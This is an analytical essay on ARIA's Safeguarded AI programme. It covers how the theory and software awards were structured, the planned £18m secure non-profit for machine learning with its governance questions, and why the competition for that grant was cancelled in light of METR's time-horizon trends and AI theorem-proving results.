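Myers got the job of combining the results. The mathematician John Baez, who once taught the head of the Topos Institute, called it "a huge job" in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025). In the same post, he reported that Dalrymple had just changed the plan. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* (2026), the theory task has become an open question about how to widen the range of systems that people can model, specify and prove safe.

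Public comments from some Creators suggest that ARIA was funding work they badly wanted to do, but the comments don't help anyone judge the attempt to unite the theorists. In the University of Oxford's announcement of their awards, Yoshida and Parker praised ARIA for "creating space to explore rigorous, formal approaches to AI safety". Thomas Morstyn, who leads another Oxford applications project, on coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, said in the same announcement that a lack of rigorous safeguards was the main obstacle to industry's adoption of AI in power systems.

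### What Creators agreed to

Dalrymple set no maximum budget for a theory proposal. Applicants could charge for their own time, postdoctoral researchers they hadn't yet recruited, and computing. He preferred them to rent computing because the contracts were short. He was keen on arrangements that are unusual in universities, such as letting a junior researcher lead a project or paying for more than 80% of a senior academic's time. He discouraged joint bids from several institutions unless the researchers would work together about once a week, but he funded at least one, from researchers at Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Strathclyde.

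ARIA normally lets Creators own what they produce, and it applied that policy to the applications teams. In return, Dalrymple asked for permission to use their data in the programme's tooling and machine-learning research, though not commercially. He also planned to agree with each applications Creator on what information it was comfortable sharing. Other participants could then see a grid operator's requirements, for example, but couldn't share them outside the programme without the operator's permission.

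Tooling Creators had to share much more of their work openly. Theorists and software teams had to publish their written work under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit, and their software under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, so that users could choose either. If they patented anything, they had to pledge not to use the patent aggressively. Dalrymple also required sociotechnical teams to publish their results and any software openly. A small company could still sell its expertise on these terms, but it would have trouble charging for the software.

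A Creator who missed the agreed milestones could lose the contract. The software teams' milestones could also change with the programme's "evolving priorities", so good work towards an abandoned goal did not guarantee further funding. When ARIA redirected the programme, however, it left the tooling Creators' contracts, funding and objectives unchanged and let every first-phase applications project run to its planned end.

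The applications teams lost the chance to compete for a second phase, although ARIA considered extending the few projects that had made exceptional progress. At most four of the nine teams could have won second-phase awards, so at least five would have had to stop anyway. ARIA can sometimes extend good work without a new competition. In the tender notice for the theory call, for example, Dalrymple kept the option of adding money, tasks and time to any contract.

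### Small awards and large ones

Small awards made sense for theory. Nobody knew which mathematics would work, and at about £160,000 a project, a complete failure would cost less than 0.3% of the programme's budget. Dalrymple could also risk funding people without a large institution behind them. He wanted to build a research community that would outlast the programme, which is easier with 22 teams than with three.

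Dalrymple funded 22 projects, six more than his own maximum. Someone has to combine their results, and the extra six projects raised the number of pairs of teams whose notations might clash from 120 to 231. Each award may have been sensible on its own, but he probably funded too many projects for one lead author to combine the results in a year.

A few large awards were the better choice for software, which needs a consistent design and people who stay long enough to finish it. Dalrymple expected some winners to start without all the staff they needed, and they would have struggled to recruit good engineers with only a year's funding. But with large awards, choosing the wrong team would cost far more and take longer to correct. In its 2026 cybersecurity call, ARIA has teams work in eight-week sprints, so it should be able to spot a poor choice much sooner.

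The first sign of a poorly chosen theory team would be the survey showing that few Creators used its results. A later sign would be that the lead author had to leave most of its work out of the definition. For a software team, the signs would be posts still vacant late in the first year and theorists who didn't recognise their own ideas in the requirements. An applications team would probably have been the wrong choice, however good its mathematics, if it had no data after several months or couldn't find an organisation willing to try its product.

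## The plan for a single non-profit machine-learning organisation

Dalrymple's 22 theory projects each cost so little that he could be wrong about several of them. For machine learning, he planned a single £18m grant to one UK non-profit, which its founders would probably have to create for the purpose. ARIA cancelled the competition for the grant in 2025 before choosing a winner, so the organisation was never set up. The detailed plan still shows what ARIA thought an organisation would need before anyone could trust it with powerful AI.

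### The four objectives

The organisation had four technical objectives, and the battery controller from the grid example can illustrate all of them.

*World-modelling* meant turning what people know into equations. The organisation would fine-tune a leading AI model (train it further on specialised examples) to help engineers write a world model. Dalrymple wanted the AI to read measurements from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and pictures of charts, repair inconsistent data, and extract models from scientific papers. It would also exchange comments with engineers about parts of the world model, as programmers do when reviewing code. For the grid, it might find a battery's charging rate in the manufacturer's documents, notice that the operator's records give a different figure, and propose a correction for an engineer to approve.

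*Coherent reasoning* was needed because a correct model is of little use if nobody can calculate anything from it. If 1,000 batteries can each either charge or discharge, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations, far too many for a computer to try one by one. Dalrymple suggested either using amortised inference, in which researchers train a neural network in advance on many questions about the model so that it can answer new ones approximately but quickly, or keeping a conventional search algorithm and using a neural network to predict where it should search first. Either way, the answers have to be consistent. A chatbot might put the chance of a blackout at 2% in the next week and 1% in the next month, which is impossible because the month includes the week.

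*Safety verification* meant providing the gatekeeper's check on whether a proposed action or plan was safe enough. As evidence, Dalrymple preferred a proven upper limit on the risk, with a proof certificate. He would also accept an estimate with a known margin of error for a given amount of computing. At minimum, he wanted coherent reasoning and a deliberate search for the worst case wherever the model gave only a range, as it might for the number of new solar panels.

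In *policy training*, researchers would train the main controller and its backup. (In machine learning, a "policy" is a rule that chooses actions.) The backup's guarantee had to be stronger and cover a wider variety of situations. Dalrymple suggested saving time by never letting the controller try an action that the verifier would reject, and by feeding every failure the verifier found back into the training. The guarantees would cover a limited period and concentrate on harm caused by the AI system, so a controller that empties the batteries just before the evening peak was more relevant than a storm that brings down power lines.

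### Why Dalrymple wanted one organisation

Researchers train the controller against the verifier, the verifier depends on the reasoning, and the reasoning depends on the world model. If the verifier rejects a controller, the fault may be in any of the four. The fault is much easier to find if the people responsible work together and can inspect everything.

Dalrymple was more worried about misuse. A method for building AI that provably meets any specification will work as well for a harmful specification as for a safe one. Someone who can prove that a controller will keep the grid's frequency within its permitted band could also look for a controller that is certain to push it outside that band. In the thesis, Dalrymple wrote that success "would substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce accidents. He therefore didn't want the results to spread irreversibly before someone had considered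 the consequences.

For this reason, the thesis calls for strict non-disclosure agreements, rules about employees' devices, and precautions against leaks of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and even of most concrete ideas for algorithms. In 2024 Dalrymple expected the organisation to keep most of its inventions as trade secrets. By April 2025 he had dropped any fixed rule on intellectual property and asked applicants to propose their own, but he still required a secure environment.

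It also explains the unusual board. In the thesis, Dalrymple wanted a diverse board to control what the organisation published or released, with the sole mission of ensuring that the benefits of AI to humanity "substantially exceed the risks". ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) extended the board's responsibility to decisions about development and deployment, and replaced this test with a duty to make those decisions "in service of humanity and society at large". This duty is harder to apply, though it sounds at least as demanding. A board member could have used the original test to ask for an estimate of benefits and risks and vote against a release that failed, whereas the later wording would let a member defend almost any decision made in good faith.

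The board could have withheld research from other parts of the programme, because Dalrymple expected the organisation to review every release, including releases to the applications teams. A conscientious board might, for example, have refused to give a grid company's developers a tool they were waiting for. Dalrymple presumably accepted this possibility, since a board that couldn't refuse would offer no protection. But ARIA would have paid £18m for research that its own Creators might not be allowed to use.

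ARIA funded research on governance alongside the applicants' own thinking about it. Dalrymple funded six sociotechnical teams, and one of them, led by Alex Petropoulos at the Centre for Future Generations, studied how organisations doing advanced AI research could use AI in their own governance.

### From expressions of interest to the final deadline

In August 2024, ARIA asked for expressions of interest before offering any funding. Individuals could volunteer as founders, executives or advisers, and companies could offer to help set up an affiliated body. ARIA could then introduce respondents to one another, which was sensible because the ideal applicants were people who hadn't yet met.

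ARIA promised the first funding call for later that year. In a subsequent notice, *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, it moved the call to 2025 and announced the £18m figure. ARIA asked there for "a single organisation" without specifying a non-profit, though it had specified one in the August request and made non-profit status a condition in the 2025 calls. It may have been reconsidering this requirement, or someone may have shortened the text.

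In Phase 1, ARIA would divide £1m among up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. Phase 2 was the £18m award. Dalrymple wanted the first phase to let more teams prepare serious proposals and to reduce the risk of the large award. The two 2025 calls give these dates:

| Step | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
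| Applications open | 2 April 2025 | 25 June 2025 |
| Deadline | 30 April 2025 | 1 October 2025 |
| Review | 19 May 2025 | 27 October 2025 |
| Applicants hear the result | 30 May 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Latest date for signing, four weeks later | 27 June 2025 | 15 December 2025 |
| Work | Until the end of September 2025 | Early 2026 to the end of 2027 |

Phase 1 applicants had four weeks to write four pages, while ARIA allowed seven to eleven weeks in its other calls for the programme. A team that signed its contract on the last permitted day would have had a little over three months before the Phase 2 deadline. The result date for Phase 2 isn't entirely certain, because elsewhere in the June call Dalrymple gave December as the expected date for announcing the final choice.

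According to ARIA's *Phase 1* (2025), a notice on a jobs website, teams that missed the first deadline could send a three-page proposal until 17 August. Teams whose proposals were good enough would get a meeting with the programme team, including Bengio, but no money. Funded teams could have at least two meetings of about 90 minutes each with Dalrymple and Bengio. Phase 2 was open to everyone, whether or not they had applied for Phase 1.

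If five teams shared the £1m equally, each would get £200,000. Two people at £15,000 a month each, including overheads, would cost £105,000 over the three and a half months. The remaining £95,000 could pay for lawyers and accountants, because ARIA relaxed its usual rules to cover advice on setting up a legal entity.

Dalrymple also reserved the right to choose nobody, and said he would set a high bar because of the size of the award. This helped protect ARIA from the temptation to give the £18m to the best of a disappointing group after a long search for founders and £1m spent on preparing them. But the warning must also have made recruitment harder, because a good engineer deciding whether to leave a secure job had to allow for the possibility that every team would lose.

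### Who could apply, and what they had to answer

The organisation had to be a non-profit based in the UK, with excellent computer security and a credible way to hire outstanding machine-learning researchers. ARIA barred for-profit companies and universities from hosting the work directly, because it didn't expect them to meet its governance and security requirements. They could still take part by creating an affiliated non-profit, which could share staff, branding, money and licences with its parent but needed its own board and legal structure.

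This was stricter than the thesis, in which Dalrymple had said the institution could be a "unit or subsidiary" of an existing organisation. In the 2025 calls he gave the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, as examples of what universities might create. Leading AI companies and firms that run critical infrastructure could apply through affiliates, and new founding teams could also apply. Foreigners were welcome if they were willing to move to the UK. The organisation could also do work other than ARIA's.

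A full proposal could have up to 50 pages, with at most ten on the research and 40 on the organisation. The one-page summary, the description of the team and the discussion of obstacles also counted towards the 50, so no applicant could use both allowances in full. For a research grant, this left surprisingly little space for the research. Applicants had at most ten pages to answer five technical questions about four difficult objectives, and an excellent research group with mediocre ideas about governance could easily have lost.

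Dalrymple asked nine questions about the organisation:

1. What is its mission statement?
2. What is its legal form, who sits on the board, how does the organisation replace them, and how can it make features such as its non-profit status as hard as possible to change?
3. Where will money come from during and after the programme, and how will the organisation keep its inventions from passing to a spin-off or another company that doesn't share its mission?
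4. What security does it need, and which parts of its work need the most protection?
5. How will it give staff and other interested parties the right incentives, and obtain enough money and computing without weakening its governance?
6. How will it recruit top researchers and engineers, and a full-time chief executive if it doesn't have one?
7. How will it manage its work, and where will its offices be?
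8. How will it remain useful to the UK and keep most of its research there?
9. How will it cooperate internationally, including with commercial AI laboratories and other countries' AI safety institutes?

The second, third and fifth questions mostly concern what happens when an organisation with high ideals needs money. Training AI is expensive, and the investors who can pay for it usually want something in return. A founder could write a good mission statement and still license the best invention exclusively to one company. Dalrymple wrote that ARIA didn't have "the answers to what the most robust governance structure looks like", and asked applicants to work them out.

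Applicants also had to show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6m, or 20% of ARIA's £18m grant, if ARIA awarded it. This money could pay for research or for other running costs. It would also make the organisation a little less dependent on ARIA, whose grant would end with the programme. The condition was hard for a new team to meet, because donors would have to commit before the organisation had a board, a record or perhaps a legal existence. A large company could meet it by promising its own money. The rule therefore favoured applicants with wealthy parent organisations, although much of the governance section was about limiting the influence of parent organisations.

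Dalrymple also asked for evidence about who would work at the organisation, ideally letters from researchers who promised to join if the proposal won. Such letters are much better evidence than a list of people the founders hope to hire.

### What £21.6m would have bought

ARIA's £18m and the minimum £3.6m from outside make £21.6m. Over 24 months, that is £0.9m a month. ARIA left the division between staff and computing to the applicants, so the following split is only an illustration:

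| Use | Each month | What it buys |
|---|---:|---|
| Staff | £540,000 | 36 people at £15,000 each, including overheads |
| Computing | £225,000 | About 154 advanced AI chips running all the time, at £2 an hour each |
| Security, premises, legal and other costs | £135,000 | No fixed quantity |

Thirty-six people would be a respectable research group, but that number depends on an average cost of £15,000 a month per person, or £180,000 a year, which assumes that most of them would accept less than a leading AI company might pay. At an average of £500,000 a year, the same money would pay for 13 people. The organisation would have to rely heavily on its mission to attract staff, and working in secret would make it harder for them to build a public reputation.

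The computing budget would be enough for fine-tuning, though perhaps only barely, and far too small to train a leading model from scratch. A common method for fine-tuning a whole model needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would need about 16 terabytes. If each of the 154 chips had 80 gigabytes, together they would have about 12 terabytes. The researchers would have to choose a smaller model, adjust only a small part of it, or rent more chips for short periods. They might also get time on the AI Research Resource, the UK's publicly funded computing for AI research, which Dalrymple mentioned in his eighth question.

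All this assumes a full staff from the first day, which no new organisation has. Suppose that eight people who had already promised to join start in January 2026, and the other 28 arrive at a steady rate until the end of September. Nine months is a reasonable time to advertise the jobs, interview, wait for people to leave their old jobs, and bring some of them to Britain. The organisation would then get about 738 person-months of work instead of 864, about 15% less.

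The loss in useful research would probably be larger. Early staff would spend much of their time interviewing, setting up secure computers and writing policies. The full group would work together for only the last 15 months, and managers would have to spend part of that time looking for the next grant. ARIA had already allowed about 16 months to create and choose the organisation, from the first request for expressions of interest to the planned start of research, which is slightly longer than the organisation would have had with its full staff.

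If the organisation had no chief executive by the spring of 2026, or the people who had signed letters were not arriving, it was unlikely to recover the lost time. Another early sign of trouble would be if nearly all the outside money came from one AI company, especially if that company also supplied the model. The board might then be formally independent but unable to refuse that company anything important.

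### The Phase 1 teams

ARIA hasn't made it easy to find out who took part. In June 2025 Dalrymple said only that he had funded "a handful of teams". On its page of funded projects, ARIA names the theory Creators, but for the cancelled machine-learning area it gives only the maximum number of teams, which was five.

An automatically compiled online list of grants names three recipients: Conjecture, Recursive Safeguarding Limited and the Manufacturing Technology Centre. No first-hand source confirms any of them, so the names, and anything they might suggest about ARIA's choices, still need checking.

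The AI company Conjecture would have been a plausible candidate. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes a research plan to build "predictably boundable systems" rather than immediately try to make a general AI that shares human aims. This plan has something in common with Dalrymple's wish to rely on narrow systems with known limits. Longterm Wiki describes Conjecture as a private company headquartered in London, so it would have needed to create an affiliated non-profit for Phase 2.

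None of the governance plans seems to be public either. Dalrymple had told Phase 1 applicants that they could publish their answers to the nine questions, and ARIA kept the right to share the general ideas in those answers with other applicants, except for anything that gave a team a competitive advantage, such as its recruitment plans. This was a clever way to improve all the proposals at once, although a team might have kept its best idea back until Phase 2. Publishing the plans after the cancellation would have been even more useful. ARIA had paid several teams to think about how a public-interest AI organisation should work, and other founders and funders could have used the results even if nobody built the gatekeeper.

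### One new organisation, several grants or an existing host

The best reason for a single organisation was that ARIA could hold one board responsible for everything dangerous. If four groups each had a piece of the technology, any of them could publish too much, sell its work or have it stolen. They would also have to exchange half-finished models, which could leak each time. And security has large fixed costs. If a secure site cost £1.5m, for example, four would use a third of the £18m.

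A single organisation would, however, keep the whole method in one place, whereas a thief who got into one of four sites would steal only part of it. The plan also relied on a single board, which could be wrong and would have been new and untested. Secrecy is worthwhile only if other developers don't release equally dangerous tools. When ARIA later changed the applications area, it acknowledged that AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The board's control over the organisation's inventions would still have mattered, but much less than Dalrymple expected when he designed it.

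Interdependence is a weaker reason for a single organisation than it looks. Dalrymple himself said that most of the machine-learning tasks could be separated, and the programme was also supposed to produce a common modelling language and proof certificates that anyone could check. With these, one team could write a grid model, another could train a controller and a third could search for the certificate, without having to trust one another. But ARIA didn't expect the full language until September 2026, so separate teams would have spent much of their time agreeing on temporary formats, while colleagues in one office could have improvised.

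Several grants could have spread the risk, which was attractive because, as Dalrymple wrote in the April call, "we don't yet know what approaches will prove most effective". But to protect itself against failure, ARIA would have had to fund competing attempts at the whole problem. Suppose it had instead given each of four teams one objective, and each team had an independent 80% chance of success. If the programme needed all four objectives, the chance of getting a working system would have been only 41%.

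Each competing team would then have a quarter of the money, enough for about nine people and 38 chips on the assumptions above. If one large organisation had a 30% chance of success, four independent small ones would each need a chance of about 8.5%, a little more than a quarter of the large one's, for at least one of them to be as likely to succeed. That seems possible if the problem mainly needs a clever idea, and unlikely if it needs a lot of engineering. The calculation also overstates the case for splitting the money, because it treats the teams' chances as independent. All four would depend on the same theory and unfinished software, and would probably fail together if either was bad.

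Starting within an established research institute might have saved several months out of 24, because it would already have managers, a payroll, offices and people who know how to hire. Dalrymple could reply that a university's researchers want to publish and a company's directors want profits, and that neither institution is likely to give an outside board the final say. He had also allowed for a compromise, in which an affiliate of an existing institution could borrow its parent's staff while keeping a separate board.

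An affiliate of an existing institute was probably the best form available under ARIA's rules. It would have kept one accountable board without asking strangers to build an organisation from scratch in two years. But ARIA could have made this easier by releasing the £18m in stages, with a few million pounds going first to a small group at an existing host, and the rest following once the group had an independent board, a secure site and most of its senior staff. The June call provided for technical milestones but set no date for deciding whether to continue, although ARIA had set one for the much smaller software awards.

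ARIA could also have funded no machine-learning team and waited for general-purpose models to acquire the same abilities. But in 2024 it couldn't know that companies would train their models to write proofs or world models, and a dedicated team would at least ensure that somebody was working on these abilities. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he now expected many of them to arrive "by default", which made a dedicated team seem much less valuable.

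His own call had a good test for this. Applicants had to choose a measure of success for each objective, find out how well existing tools did, and forecast the results over two years, allowing for general progress in AI and assuming no slowdown. Suppose existing tools could solve 20% of a set of verification problems in 2025, and an applicant forecast 70% by the end of 2027. If ordinary commercial models were likely to reach 60% by then anyway, the grant would be responsible for only 10 of the 50 percentage points of improvement.

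## Why the machine-learning organisation was cancelled

Applicants for the £18m grant had to forecast how much of their planned progress ordinary AI models would make without them. ARIA stopped the competition before it could use the forecasts to choose a winner. By then Dalrymple had himself predicted that ordinary models would soon do so much of the work that he probably wouldn't fund anybody.

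### How ARIA took the decision

Dalrymple described the decision in an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025. He had told Nora Ammann, the programme's Technical Specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would more likely than not choose no team. Rowstron replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" It hadn't occurred to Dalrymple that he could do this so late in the process, but he quickly agreed. They then called Ilan Gur, the chief executive, who agreed too.

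The decision came some weeks before the interview. Dalrymple recalled that applications were due to close soon, and his June call had set the deadline for 1 October 2025. He also spoke of choosing no team as something that hadn't happened yet, and the review of proposals wasn't due until 27 October. The conversation therefore probably took place in September, about two months before ARIA published his explanation.

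Dalrymple had warned applicants from the start that he might fund nobody, but he had expected to decide that by reading their proposals. Without Rowstron's question, he would probably have carried on for another two months out of habit. In his account he named only Ammann, Rowstron and Gur. He didn't mention consulting anyone outside ARIA, or Yoshua Bengio, the Scientific Director, who had been due to meet the applicants.

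He gave up the old use of the money well before he had worked out a new one, and he was grateful that ARIA had let him stop the selection quickly and then take his time over a new plan. In November he still called his favourite idea for the programme's next demonstration a "current leading hypothesis", and ARIA didn't publish the new thesis until May 2026.

### What happened to the applicants

Dalrymple didn't say in the interview how ARIA told the applicants, how many there were, or whether any had already submitted a proposal. ARIA's funding page now has one sentence about the cancellation, attributing it to "a strategic pivot". Below that, ARIA has left up the old description, which still states that it "will award £18m to a non-profit entity".

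Teams with Phase 1 grants lost their chance at the large award, but probably not much of the money ARIA had promised them, because the grants covered work until the end of September. Applicants without a Phase 1 grant had to fund their proposals themselves. Two people working full-time for the 14 weeks from the competition's opening to its deadline would have put more than six months of labour into their proposal.

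Some applicants had presumably also found donors for the required £3.6m and researchers willing to sign letters. Those promises were conditional on ARIA's award, so the cancellation released the donors and researchers from them. No team seems to have announced that it would build the organisation with other money.

Stopping early spared the applicants from waiting until at least 17 November to hear about a grant that ARIA didn't expect to make. But people considering whether to leave a job for ARIA's next large competition will remember that it may end before anyone reads their proposal.

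### The argument for stopping

Dalrymple's reasoning has three steps:

1. General-purpose AI models were improving faster than he had expected when he designed the programme.
2. They would therefore soon acquire many of the abilities that the organisation was supposed to develop, whether or not ARIA paid for them.
3. The £18m would consequently do more good elsewhere, in the tooling area.

To support the first step, he said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected at the time, and that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had found the same in its evaluations. His evidence was a run of four or five models, which is much better than one impressive release.

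But part of that run was already visible when Dalrymple opened the competition in June 2025. METR had published its best-known analysis, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that March, two weeks before the Phase 1 call. Dalrymple clearly knew the problem might arise, because he asked for a forecast that allowed for general progress, and in April he had asked applicants how they would use "increasingly automated AI R&D capabilities" to speed up their own work. His mistake, if it was one, was to plan for faster progress within the project without deciding how much progress would make the project unnecessary.

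He said only that "many" of the abilities would arrive, so whether the second step holds depends on which ones were missing from the list and how much the programme needed them.

The third step also relies on an unstated assumption. The organisation was meant to be a secure, independent home for dangerous technology as well as a source of new abilities. If ARIA could do better by spending the money elsewhere, then either that home was worth fairly little or ARIA could get something similar another way. Dalrymple didn't discuss this in the interview.

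His low expectation of finding a winner did not by itself justify stopping. If he thought there was a 40% chance that some team would be good enough, he could have kept that chance by paying for a few weeks of reviewing, and he could still have rejected every team afterwards. Stopping at once made sense only if even an excellent team was no longer worth £18m. He may also have found the Phase 1 teams unconvincing. He gave the falling value of the work as his reason, but a funder would rarely say in public that the people it had just paid were disappointing.

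### What METR measures

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50%. Length is measured by the time a skilled person would need, not the time the AI takes. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times people doing them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results, because models usually do well on short tasks and badly on long ones.

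In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the result is one half. If *b* is 1, the model reaches 80% only on tasks a quarter as long, so a model with a horizon of four hours would be 80% reliable on tasks of one hour. Nobody would let a controller with a 50% horizon of four hours run a power grid for four hours.

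In the 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. The models of 2025 fitted the faster trend. METR estimated a horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 164 days later, in August. At the seven-month doubling rate, the horizon would have grown to roughly 1 hour 45 minutes by then, but METR estimated GPT-5's at 2 hours 17 minutes.

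That was about half an hour longer than expected. Dalrymple could reasonably infer that progress was ahead of the old trend, but not by how much. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's January 2026 revision with a new set of tasks, made the gap look larger. It gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at 60. Judging the September 2025 decision by these later figures would credit Dalrymple with better evidence than he had.

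In the revision, METR put the doubling time at 196 days if the series starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023, and 89 days if it starts in 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon. These differences matter a great deal over the 24 months the organisation was supposed to operate. The table starts from the 320-minute horizon METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026, about when the organisation would have begun work, and counts 40 hours as a working week.

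| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 207 days | 3.5 | About 12-fold | 1.5 working weeks |
| 4 months | 6.0 | 64-fold | 8.5 working weeks |
| 89 days | 8.2 | About 300-fold | 39 working weeks |

On the slowest of these trends, a general-purpose model at the end of the project could do tasks that take an engineer a week and a half, which would make it a useful assistant to a research group of 36 people. On the fastest, it could do tasks that take most of a year, and might do a large part of the group's job.

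METR had published the slow trend before ARIA opened either phase of the competition, so that trend can't have been the reason for the cancellation. If 12-fold growth made a dedicated organisation pointless, Dalrymple should never have invited applications. The case for changing his mind depends on the evidence for a faster trend, which is based on fewer models.

Later results suggest that he was right to take it seriously, but they don't settle how fast models are improving. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) estimated in May that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, three times the January figure for Claude Opus 4.5. METR also warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because its present tasks include too few long ones. Correcting a modelling problem it found in March had already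 lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The chart therefore became least reliable at the task lengths that would have mattered most to the organisation.

Some independent evidence supports an acceleration. Nora Ammann wrote the new thesis after succeeding Dalrymple as Programme Director. In it, she cites METR's revision and an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index is produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Dalrymple had published the first version of his thesis two months before the change, when it was still sensible to plan on the old rate.

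### From software tasks to safe controllers

All this is only indirect evidence about the four objectives. METR's tasks resemble jobs a programmer might get, with clear instructions and an outcome that can usually be scored. An engineer who writes a world model of a grid has to decide what to include, question people who know the equipment, and notice when a plausible assumption is false. If she leaves out a way for the grid to fail, no automatic test will detect the omission.

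The measure could even be too pessimistic about proofs and too optimistic about world models, because a 50% success rate could be more than enough for the first and far too low for the second. An AI searching for a proof doesn't have to be reliable. If it fails nine times and succeeds once, the proof checker rejects the nine failures, and only computing time is lost. But if a world model is wrong nine times in ten, its users have no safe way to find the one good result.

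The same difference affects which abilities companies are likely to develop. They train their best models partly by letting them attempt many problems and rewarding correct answers, so they want problems that a computer can mark. Dalrymple argued in the November interview that leading AI companies are eager for new ones. A proof checker is an unusually good marker because the model has to prove that its code is correct in every case, and can't earn a reward by passing a few tests. He planned to release the programme's tools openly so that companies could use them in training.

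Some of the abilities he expected "by default" would therefore arrive with ARIA's help. He hoped that companies with far larger budgets would do the machine learning if ARIA gave them the problems and the checker. This was a clever way to save £18m, but it works much better for objectives that a computer can check.

### Formal proofs and long coding tasks

AI-written formal proofs provide the best support for Dalrymple's forecast. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert and colleagues, 2025) described AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind trained on millions of problems translated into a language that a proof checker can read. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest problem in the competition. Together with a separate system for geometry, it matched the score of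 a silver medallist, although it needed days of computing and the contestants had only hours.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had similar success with a model that anyone can download. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model proved 88.9% of a standard set of school and olympiad competition problems, but only 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a difficult contest for North American undergraduates. The researchers used DeepSeek's general-purpose model to break each hard problem into smaller steps, then trained a specialised prover on the results.

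Neither system learned to write proofs as a side effect of general training, so to that extent the original plan was correct that proof-writing needed special work. But companies did that work without ARIA's money. DeepMind announced its olympiad result in July 2024, and DeepSeek released its prover in April 2025, the month ARIA opened Phase 1. Even before he advertised the grant, Dalrymple had good reason to doubt that proof search needed a new non-profit.

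A competition problem is still much easier to use than a problem from the grid, because someone has already stated exactly what must be proved. In the new thesis, Ammann argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to focus their checking on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. In its current call for software proofs, ARIA expects teams to use AI to produce proofs that would otherwise be impractical, but it still looks for human experts in formal methods and proof engineering.

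General-purpose models have also become much better at long programming jobs. Ammann's main example is *MirrorCode* (Adamczewski, Rein and colleagues, 2026), published with Epoch AI. In this test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its own version of a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help. The researchers estimated that a human engineer would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. That is 80 to 680 working hours, far more than METR can measure reliably.

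This job especially suited an AI because it had an existing toolkit to copy and a way to compare the results. It was also a single success, while METR's horizon is an average over many attempts. Ammann uses it to support the claim that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but the example doesn't show that much. Even so, a group that had planned to hire a dozen engineers to write training software could reasonably ask in 2026 whether it needed so many.

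AI models that were better at coding would also have helped the organisation's own staff. Thirty-six researchers using them might have achieved what Dalrymple once expected from a much larger group. But to justify the grant, they would have had to achieve sufficiently more than everyone else with the same models. They might have done so on objectives that companies were ignoring, but probably not on proof search.

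The speed of progress would have caused another difficulty. If the horizon of general models doubles every four months, it grows nearly fivefold in the nine months the new organisation might have needed to hire its staff. A specialised model based on the best system of January 2026 could easily have been worse than the general models on sale by the autumn. The researchers would have had to repeat the specialised training on newer models, and £225,000 a month of computing wouldn't have allowed them to do this often.

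### World models and reasoning

Dalrymple's forecast looks weaker for world models. By 2026, general-purpose models could write equations and simulation code, but the programme needed them to produce a world model with the right uncertainties, explain where each assumption came from, and help people find the mistakes.

In May 2026 Ammann still presented this as work to be done. She wanted tools that would let people and AI develop a world model together, moving between an expert's informal description and a formal version. The tools would also expose hidden assumptions to an auditor. She was still asking how to formally model a wider range of systems. For areas such as climate and epidemiology, she suggested that checking might have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, because the causes are too uncertain.

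Her thesis is somewhat biased evidence, because the head of a research programme has to present its problems as unsolved. The applications projects don't settle the matter either. ARIA reports that the team at HASH, the company working on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library and mathematical models of their processes. This shows that much of the necessary knowledge was in people's heads and not in documents. But Dalrymple had always intended people to build the first applications models largely by hand, so the project doesn't prove that AI would have failed.

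It is even harder to find a general laboratory that has met the second objective, coherent reasoning. A larger chatbot will probably contradict itself less often than a smaller one, but that doesn't guarantee coherence. It can also write an ordinary program that does the calculation consistently. That is good enough for a small model, but for a large one the original problem remains, because the program still has to finish in a reasonable time.

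### Controllers with certificates

The programme's original purpose was to build a controller with a proof certificate, and this is the area where general laboratories have contributed least. The techniques mostly come from academic groups. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate and colleagues, 2021) showed how a neural network can learn the certificate itself. A Lyapunov function is a score that keeps falling as a system moves towards its resting state, and finding one proves that the system is stable. In the paper's method, one program trains a small network to act as the score. A second program uses exact mathematics to search for any state in which the score doesn't fall. If it finds one, it adds that state to the training examples and the first program trains the network again. If it proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid.

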